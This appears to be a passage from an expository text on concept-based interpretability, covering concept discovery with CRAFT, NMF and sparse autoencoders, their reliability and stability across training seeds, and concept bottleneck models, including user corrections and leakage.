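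Late layers tend to merge concepts that belong to the same class, so some of the patterns CRAFT finds are hard to understand. For such a concept, the user can take the highest-scoring 10% of crops and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. About 75% of participants who were shown a crop thought it fitted the sub-concept better than the broader one.

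CRAFT measures importance by manipulating concept scores. It multiplies each concept's score by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network and records the class score Y. With Mᵢ as the random number for concept i, the importance of that concept is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The index for concept i is the share of the variation in Y that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 points and do not interact, then Y = 3M₁ + M₂ and the indices are 9/10 and 1/10. A concept that contributed −3 points would also get 9/10, because the index measures the size of an effect but not its direction. In tests that removed or restored concepts in order of importance, ranking by this index tracked the class score better than ranking by TCAV.

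Fel, Picard and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people predict a network's output on new images. For a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT explanations were right 95.5% of the time by the third session, compared with 72.7% for ACE, 84.1% for the best heat maps and 62.9% for no explanation. CRAFT's lead over heat maps was small for a network that classified leaves. In a third task, with two species of fox, none of the methods improved people's predictions.

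### One equation for four methods

Clustering and factorisation look like different techniques, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they solve the same problem. Each looks for a matrix of scores U and a matrix of concept vectors V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the real and the rebuilt activations. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to be. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and extends the scheme to concept bottleneck models.

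The table gives the constraints, along with results for ResNet-50, an image classifier. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured instability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images and comparing the vectors. Lower values mean more stable concepts. They did not include sparse autoencoders in this comparison.

| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
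| k-means, as in ACE | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF, as in ICE and CRAFT | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes U, and each row has few non-zero scores | – | – |

PCA rebuilt the activations best and gave the least stable concepts. K-means did the reverse, and NMF came between the two on both measures.

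The same scheme describes extraction as two functions, an encoder that turns activations into concept scores and a decoder that turns the scores back into activations. With k-means, the encoder finds the nearest cluster centre and the decoder returns that centre. With NMF, the encoder finds the non-negative scores that best reconstruct the activation from fixed concept vectors, and the decoder adds up the vectors weighted by those scores.

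### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become a common way to discover concepts in language models, mainly because they can find more concept vectors than a layer has units. Researchers want this because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that the model encodes many concepts in combinations of neurons.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. In the notation used here, with z for the activations and u for the concept scores, it is

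u = σ(W_enc z + b_enc) and ẑ = W_dec u + b_dec.

The function σ sets many scores to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a concept vector, which researchers in this field call a feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

‖z − ẑ‖² + α Σᵢ uᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large scores, which pushes most of them to zero. α sets the balance between the two terms. A newer version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest scores for each input.

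The penalty can give a less accurate reconstruction a lower loss. Let z = (3, 1), and suppose the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and a third of length 1 pointing towards (2.8, 1.1). The first two features reconstruct z exactly with scores of 3 and 1. The third gives (2.8, 1.1) with a score of about 3, for a squared error of 0.05. With α = 0.1, the single feature has the lower loss, at 0.05 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.35 compared with 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 for the exact solution. With α = 0.01, the exact solution has the lower loss, at 0.04 compared with 0.08. The choice of α therefore helps determine which concepts the SAE finds.

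The original purpose of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was to list what a model represents, but engineers can also add SAE features to the model's activations to steer its behaviour.

### From examples to names

A discovery method outputs a vector without a name. For image networks, researchers usually look at the segments or crops with the highest scores and choose a word for what they have in common. In the astronaut example, they chose the name "ski pants" this way. The network contains only a direction that crops of such trousers activate strongly, and another viewer might have called it "padded fabric".

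An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to name by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. Researchers usually collect the passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this procedure to a 2023 project that described the neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL.

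A second language model tests each description by using it to predict how strongly each word in a text activates the feature. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In the 2023 project, only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Two tests that need less compute are now common. In "detection", the language model judges which passages activate the feature, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate it.

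Feldhus and Kopf note that these descriptions are often too broad and change with the wording of the request and the choice of model. A high score may also partly reflect the skill of the predicting model. Because the descriptions are based on the examples with the strongest activations, they can miss what causes weaker ones.

### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

If the decoder rebuilds the activations well, the concepts should contain most of what the model needs to make its predictions. Kůr and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They replace the activations z = h(x) with their reconstruction and run the rest of the model, which gives a reconstructed model

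f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))).

They then define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The *reconstruction error* RE is the distance between the activations and their reconstruction.
- The *fidelity error* FE is the difference between the outputs of f and f_A.
- The *model completeness error* MCE is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

The theorem is

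MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE,

where L limits how fast g can change: moving the activations by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. The left inequality holds because decoding the scores and applying g is one of the functions that MCE considers, and the best function cannot do worse. The right inequality follows from the definition of L, since the reconstruction moves each activation by some distance and g can multiply that distance by L at most.

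The bird classifier from the "beak" example had the parrot score g(z) = 2z₁ − z₂. Suppose a photograph has the activations (3, 1), and k-means reconstructs them as the nearest cluster centre, (2.8, 1.1). The difference is (0.2, −0.1), which has length √0.05. L is the length of (2, −1), or √5. The original parrot score is 5 and the reconstructed score is 5.6 − 1.1 = 4.5, so the output error is 0.5. The bound is √5 × √0.05 = 0.5, which equals the output error.

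The two agree because the reconstruction error points in the direction (2, −1), in which g changes fastest. A reconstruction of (2.9, 0.8) would have had an error of the same size but left the parrot score at 5.

A second photograph shows how the three quantities can differ. Its activations are (2.7, 1.0), its parrot score is 4.4, and it has the same nearest centre as the first. The reconstructed model gives both photographs 4.5, so its errors are 0.5 and 0.1, and FE is 0.36. Since both photographs have identical concept scores, any function of those scores must give them the same output. The best such output is 4.7, which gives an MCE of 0.30. L × RE is 0.42, so the theorem's inequality becomes 0.30 ≤ 0.36 ≤ 0.42.

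Kůr and colleagues tested the theorem on ResNet-50 with five extraction methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the theorem's bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it at an earlier layer. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output. They also trained new functions to predict the model's outputs from the concept scores, which reduced the error by at most about 9%.

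The reconstructed model also limits what an explanation can account for. If both g and the decoder are linear apart from a constant, the concepts' contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the output of f_A. For the first photograph they add up to 4.5, and the other 0.5 of the parrot score is not attributed to any concept. Kůr and colleagues have a similar bound for curved decoders, but in their tests it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it is of little practical use.

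### Accurate concepts can still be meaningless

None of these guarantees makes a concept understandable. If every neuron counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and all three errors are zero, but the user has learned nothing about what the neurons mean.

Many sets of concept vectors also give the same reconstruction. The point (3, 1) is both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (0.8, −0.6). Both pairs can rebuild every point in the plane without error, so reconstruction error cannot show which pair is better, even though only the second includes the "beak" direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. The constraints in the table narrow the choice, but people still have to judge the result.

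Zhang and colleagues tested 157 participants on concepts from three of the methods. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match it with one of five sets of example images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, participants were right 74.4% of the time with concepts from NMF, 66.3% with clusters and 37.8% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. PCA had the lowest accuracy even though it had the best fidelity of the three methods. Participants were about equally confident with PCA and NMF concepts, at 78% for both, so their confidence did not show whether they had understood the concepts. Accuracy was also lowest with PCA for the other two networks, but the advantage of NMF over clustering was statistically significant for only one of the three networks.

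### Different seeds, different concepts

If a discovery method reveals concepts that belong to the model, running it twice should give the same ones. Researchers can test this for SAEs by repeating the training and changing only the seed, the number that determines the random initial weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with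 a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in the detection test. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that it should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

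Gerasimov and colleagues replied with a larger experiment. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They again used a threshold of 0.7, but compared only the decoder weights. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. The two experiments used different models, parts of the model and matching rules, so these results do not contradict the earlier 42%.

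The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words than to phrases or meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

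Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the ambiguity in the (3, 1) example. If several features lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of vectors, and the seed affects which set it finds. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of latent space, though the individual vectors differed. This suggests that the region is a property of the model, while the vectors found within it depend on the SAE's training run. They caution that they have not shown this for every unstable feature.

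Match rates also depend on how long the SAEs train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and reports that 19.8% of features matched between seeds after 200 million activations. SAEs of the same size trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations had almost no matches. A low rate may therefore mean that training was too short, but some features remain unstable even after long training. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

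The type of SAE makes a bigger difference to stability. On GPT-2, an SAE with the penalty on large scores had 0.3% unstable features and explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE with about as many active features had 9.8% unstable features and explained 89.2% of the variance. As with PCA and k-means, the more accurate method was less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE and nearly as accurate, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

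### Concepts that split or absorb each other

The number of features also affects which concepts an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that a larger SAE may replace one feature of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a small SAE might have a feature for "bird", while a larger one has features for "parrot", "owl" and "gull" but none for birds in general. Neither set of features is wrong, but a user who asks whether the model has a concept of "bird" could get a different answer from each SAE.

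*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. An SAE may have a feature for "starts with the letter L" that is active on most such words but not on "lion", because a separate "lion" feature already includes the "L" direction. Suppose the activations for "lion" are the sum of an "L" direction and a "lion" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Two separate features would each need a score of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a score of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the loss function penalizes it less. The "L" feature then has a score of 0 on "lion", which makes its description wrong for that word, and its strongest examples would not reveal the error.

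*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists splitting and absorption among the failure modes of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different random seeds differ. They found no sign of it in their own SAEs, though they say the available test may not suit the part of the model they studied.

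### Concepts in a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so if a method finds equally convincing concepts there, its results on a trained network are weaker evidence of what that network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with randomised weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so a word had a different representation each time it appeared.

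A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then took the fuzzing test. In many settings, the scores for randomised models were close to those for trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed for larger ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer language models and chess models, in which trained networks did better than randomised ones.

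The likely reason is that text already has structure. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word 'often'" will score well. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts. The description scores did not show this difference, since they measure whether a description fits a feature, not whether the model had to learn it.

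Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's results on the random network are not necessarily wrong, because such a network preserves information about words. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a randomised model. Reproducibility is a useful measure for that comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features remained stable across seeds, although the features' descriptions could still score highly.

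## Building concepts into the model

Researchers use both labelled examples and discovery methods to look for concepts in a network that was not trained to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, raise two objections to this. The network may never have learned the concept a user asks about. And even if a probe predicts the concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes, which makes it hard to test whether the network's prediction depends on it. In the earlier example, erasing "beak" could also lower the score for "red".

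A model can be built so that every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts, which leaves little to extract after training. Users can read the layer's values to explain a prediction and change them to control it.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model splits into h and g as before, but each unit where they meet represents a named concept. The first stage computes k concept scores, ĉ = h(x), and the second computes the output from these scores alone, ŷ = g(ĉ). Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network design by resizing one layer to k units and adding a penalty for wrong concept scores. Each training example needs an input x, its true concepts c and the right answer y.

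Let L_C measure the error in the concept scores and L_Y the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training, with all sums over the training examples:

- *Independent*: h minimises Σ L_C(h(x), c), and g separately minimises Σ L_Y(g(c), y).
- *Sequential*: h trains in the same way and then stays fixed, while g minimises Σ L_Y(g(h(x)), y).
- *Joint*: h and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ L_C(h(x), c)].

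With independent training, g learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones after training. Sequential training lets g adapt to h's usual mistakes. Joint training also lets h adjust the concept scores to improve the answer, and λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a bird classifier has the concepts "hooked beak" and "bright feathers", and answers "parrot" when

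4 × hooked beak + 2 × bright feathers − 3

is above 0. For one photograph, h gives scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The total is 0.8 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.4, so the answer is "not a parrot". A birdwatcher notices that a leaf covers part of the beak, which is clearly hooked, and sets that score to 1. The total becomes 4 + 1.8 − 3 = 2.8 and the answer changes to "parrot". Only g has to run again, and the score for "bright feathers" stays at 0.9.

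The same change also explains the first answer by showing that the model would have answered "parrot" if its score for "hooked beak" had been above 0.3. This describes the model, not birds. Koh and colleagues point out that a concept need not cause what it helps predict. For example, a bottleneck can use swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and doesn't cause it.

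Some corrections are ambiguous. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on bottleneck models, notes that a score of 0 can mean that a concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak or that nobody knows whether it is present. When a user sets a score to 0, g receives the same number whichever of these the user means.

### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

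Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify birds from 200 species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on each task and used linear probes to predict the concepts from its activations.

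| Model | Knee grade, error | Knee concepts, error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors. On knee grading, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network, and a sequential bottleneck matched it with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the ordinary network was more accurate.

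The probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks predicted them, which supports the first objection to explaining a network after training. But the bottlenecks had an advantage, because concept labels were used to train all of h, while each probe could only combine activations that were already fixed. The bird result is also weakened because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network could get the attributes right by recognising the species first.

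Corrections were simulated by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others, but it was best when all ten concepts were corrected, as expected given that its g had learned from true values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

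Bottleneck models were also more accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share attributes such as wing colour, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues do not expect this benefit from every set of concepts.

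### When the listed concepts are not enough

The ten knee concepts suited their task unusually well, because doctors use them to assign the grade. For most tasks, nobody has a complete list. According to Knab and colleagues, once the concepts are known, the input should give no further information about the answer. If the list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Designers then face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since they can recover the accuracy by adding concepts or making g more complex, but this makes the explanations harder to follow.

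A simple way to recover accuracy is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found that corrections then had little effect on the answers, since g could get much of what it needed from the extra units. They instead gave each concept more room. Their model computes two vectors from the input for each concept i, one for "present" (cᵢ⁺) and one for "absent" (cᵢ⁻), and a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. It then passes g the mixture

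ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.

If the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 0.1, g receives a mixture of one-tenth the "present" vector and nine-tenths the "absent" vector. If a user corrects the probability to 1, g receives only the "present" vector. To prepare g for such corrections, training randomly replaces predicted probabilities with their true values, each with a 25% chance in the main experiments.

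The concept embedding model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on a task with 256 classes of celebrity photographs and only six labelled concepts. Its accuracy also improved when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected its concepts, and a few wrong corrections harmed it less than they harmed plain bottlenecks. The researchers suggest this is because even the wrong vector carries information that helps g find the answer. Because of that extra information, the concept's name does not fully describe what g receives.

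### Turning a trained network into a bottleneck

Labelling a whole training set with concepts takes a lot of work. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a trained network. They extract a vector for each concept with a linear probe, as in TCAV, using 50 pairs of images that can come from a different data set. Each concept score is a projection onto the concept's vector, as in the "beak" example. They then train a new g, a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, on these scores. The explanation describes exactly how the new model gets from the scores to its output, but it no longer describes the original network.

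How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on the concepts. For skin lesions, a bottleneck with eight concepts scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general concepts. A hybrid version, which adds a second path that predicts directly from the activations, reached 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* notes that in a similar design, such a path keeps the accuracy but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

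Because g is a weighted sum, an engineer can also correct the model for every input at once. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to 0 and scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the same total. If "dog", "wood" and "legs" had weights of 2, 1 and 1, the new weights would be 0, 2 and 2.

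Across ten such scenarios, the edit raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% without new training data. Retraining on pictures from the test setting gave 85.9%. Removing the weight without rescaling gave 68.6%, so the rescaling accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The same edit raised the hybrid's accuracy less, from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the second path still carried information about the dog.

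In those scenarios the engineer knew which concept was misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to find the misleading concepts themselves. For each of nine classifiers, participants saw the ten concepts with the highest weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense. They took about 34 seconds per classifier and raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. This is stronger evidence than simulated corrections, although the screen already showed participants which class had the problem.

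In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also automated the choice of concepts, which users otherwise have to make themselves. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to list features that help recognise each class, things often seen near it and broader categories it belongs to. They deleted concepts that were long, duplicated, rarely visible or nearly the same as a class name. To replace human labels, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They trained one unit per concept so that its activations across the images rose and fell with CLIP's scores for that concept, and dropped units that followed the scores poorly.

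On ImageNet, this gave 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Each class used only 25 to 35 of the concepts. An ordinary network with an equally sparse last layer reached 74.4%, so using named concepts lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points beyond the loss from sparsity. But the names are only as reliable as CLIP, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP does worse on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that doctors look for in skin lesions.

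### How concept scores can carry the answer

A bottleneck can predict every concept correctly and still mislead its users. Suppose a model distinguishes parrots from gulls using only the concept "beak", and every photograph shows a beak. The presence of a beak then can't identify the bird. But if the concept predictor h gives every parrot a score of 0.9 and every gull 0.7, the label predictor g can classify every bird correctly by answering "parrot" for scores above 0.8 and "gull" otherwise. Both scores are above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the concept predictions are also all correct.

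Concept scores can carry information about the answer that does not belong to the concept, which researchers call *leakage*. For example, a model might score "beak" at 0.7 for gulls and 1 for parrots. If a user confirms that a gull has a beak by changing its score from 0.7 to 1, the model wrongly predicts "parrot", even though the user's correction is true.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage with handwritten digits. Their concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. They trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor h received no information about odd and even. However, a concept score reflects how far a digit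 lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". This distance varies with the digit's shape, and the label predictor g could use that variation to help tell odd from even.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent concepts, in which the model had to predict whether at least two were present. A network given the true values of only two concepts scored 0.875, where 1 is perfect. A joint bottleneck with units for the same two concepts scored 0.999, so its concept scores must have carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled unit did not reliably capture the missing concept. In another of their tests, training the units to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

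The consequences could be serious in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model learns to encode that information in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may also erase the information about spread.

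### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Most measures compare a *soft* score, which can take any value between 0 and 1, with a *hard* one, which is either 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c),

the information that the soft scores ĉ give about the answer y when the hard values c are already known. In the example with equal numbers of parrots and gulls, the hard value is always 1 and leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the bird. The soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

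Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much information a learned score and the true concept each give about the answer. In one of their examples, the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, the true first concept gives about 0.31 bits of information about the answer. A score that fully determined the answer would give 0.81 bits, and the difference of 0.50 would be leakage. In their experiment with weak concept training (λ = 0.01), the first concept's scores resembled the answer more than the concept. They also measure how much information each score gives about the other concepts. Together, the two measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how well models responded to corrections.

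*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage with classifiers instead of information theory. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer and adding the rest one at a time. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifier trained on predicted concepts outperforms the other. Like Parisini and colleagues' measure, this one needs true concept labels, which automated bottlenecks lack. Knab and colleagues found no standard way to measure leakage.

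The most direct remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before g receives them. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), bottlenecks with irrelevant concepts were highly accurate with soft scores, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible if the scores are hard and training is independent, because g then never learns from predicted scores. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, since they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture much of the structure of simple images. Both can be right, because independent training stops g from learning to use hidden information in h's scores, but a long enough list of true concepts can still identify an input without explaining much about it.

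Hard scores and independent training can also reduce accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal to keep the concept scores hard, send the information they leave out through a separate channel, and model how the concepts depend on each other. This keeps the extra information out of the concept scores, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

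The problem is worse in concept embedding models, because each concept's vector is computed from the input and can hold much more than whether the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present these models as a way past the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues disagree. They found that the models' accuracy comes mainly from extra information about the answer, and conclude that the models favour accuracy over interpretability. The earlier finding that wrong corrections did little harm fits this view.

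### Bottlenecks from discovered concepts

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the model cannot learn from the data or that do not help with the task. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore take the concepts from a trained network. They train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and remove features that are almost never active. For each remaining feature, they show the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and ask it to name the feature.

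Once the autoencoder's features have been extracted and named, GPT-4.1 marks each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new layer learns from these labels. This layer serves as the bottleneck instead of the autoencoder's features, because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. Training on the labels improves the match between a unit and its name, but the unit may no longer match the original feature.

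De Santis and colleagues also limit how many concepts contribute to each decision. In a bottleneck with thousands of concepts, the few shown in an explanation may matter less than the rest combined, and many small contributions can together leak the answer. They cite a 2023 finding that bottlenecks built from random words were about as accurate as those built from sensible concepts. High accuracy therefore does not show that the concepts mean anything. When every method had the same limit on concepts per decision, bottlenecks built from discovered concepts were consistently more accurate than earlier types.

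### Tests where the right rule is known

The evidence for bottlenecks comes from a narrow set of tasks. More than 80% of the works that Knab and colleagues reviewed use only images, and few include user studies. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers use the same collection of bird photographs. Some of the collection's labels are noisy or missing, so a failure could come from the model or from the data. The paper introduces artificial tasks to separate the two.

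In one task, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types according to features such as the shape of the head and feet. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A plain bottleneck that used the concepts from the true rule was right 84.5% of the time, or 92.0% once every concept was corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced "pointy feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training data, as human annotators might have done. But 40% of the test robots had foot shapes that were not on the list. Even with every concept corrected, accuracy was 85.7%, lower than the ordinary network's.

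Three more flexible designs, including concept embedding models, also failed to beat the ordinary network in that setting. The embedding model's vectors carried information about foot shape that the list of concepts left out, and a probe could read the new shapes from them with 99% accuracy. But g had learned from robots with other feet and made little use of this information, which therefore did not make up for the missing concept.

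Corrections did the most damage when automated methods had supplied the concepts or their labels. For a label-free bottleneck with labels from CLIP, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To check the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. No concept switched between present and absent, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had depended on its exact scores, as in the parrot and gull example. The same drop appeared on two real data sets.

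Someone's average accuracy on concepts is a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. A language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80% of the robots' concepts correctly. But when the bottleneck used the true rule's concepts or the annotators' list, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that the bottleneck most often got wrong.

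Bottlenecks did much better than an ordinary network at checking completed Sudoku boards, where each of 27 concepts represents whether one row, column or block is valid. Models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of those they answered. A plain bottleneck answered 79.8% of the boards without help, and an ordinary network answered 2.6%. This is probably because the bottleneck learns the 27 checks separately from the rule that combines them, while the ordinary network has to learn the checks and the rule together.

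This advantage depends on predicting the concepts very accurately. One wrong concept is enough to reject a valid board, so if each of the 27 checks independently fails with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. With blurrier images, the bottleneck answered only 58.8% of the boards and left the rest to people, who could help by checking its concepts. Checking up to three concepts per board raised the share of work saved to 66.6%, after subtracting the effort of the checks, and checking all 27 saved no more.

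## Changing concepts to control the model

A bottleneck model lets users correct a concept because its designers gave each concept its own unit. Most trained networks have no such units, but people want to change their behaviour too. Some researchers therefore value concepts mainly for controlling a model. They consider a concept vector useful if changing it changes the model's behaviour as intended, even if nobody uses it to explain a prediction.

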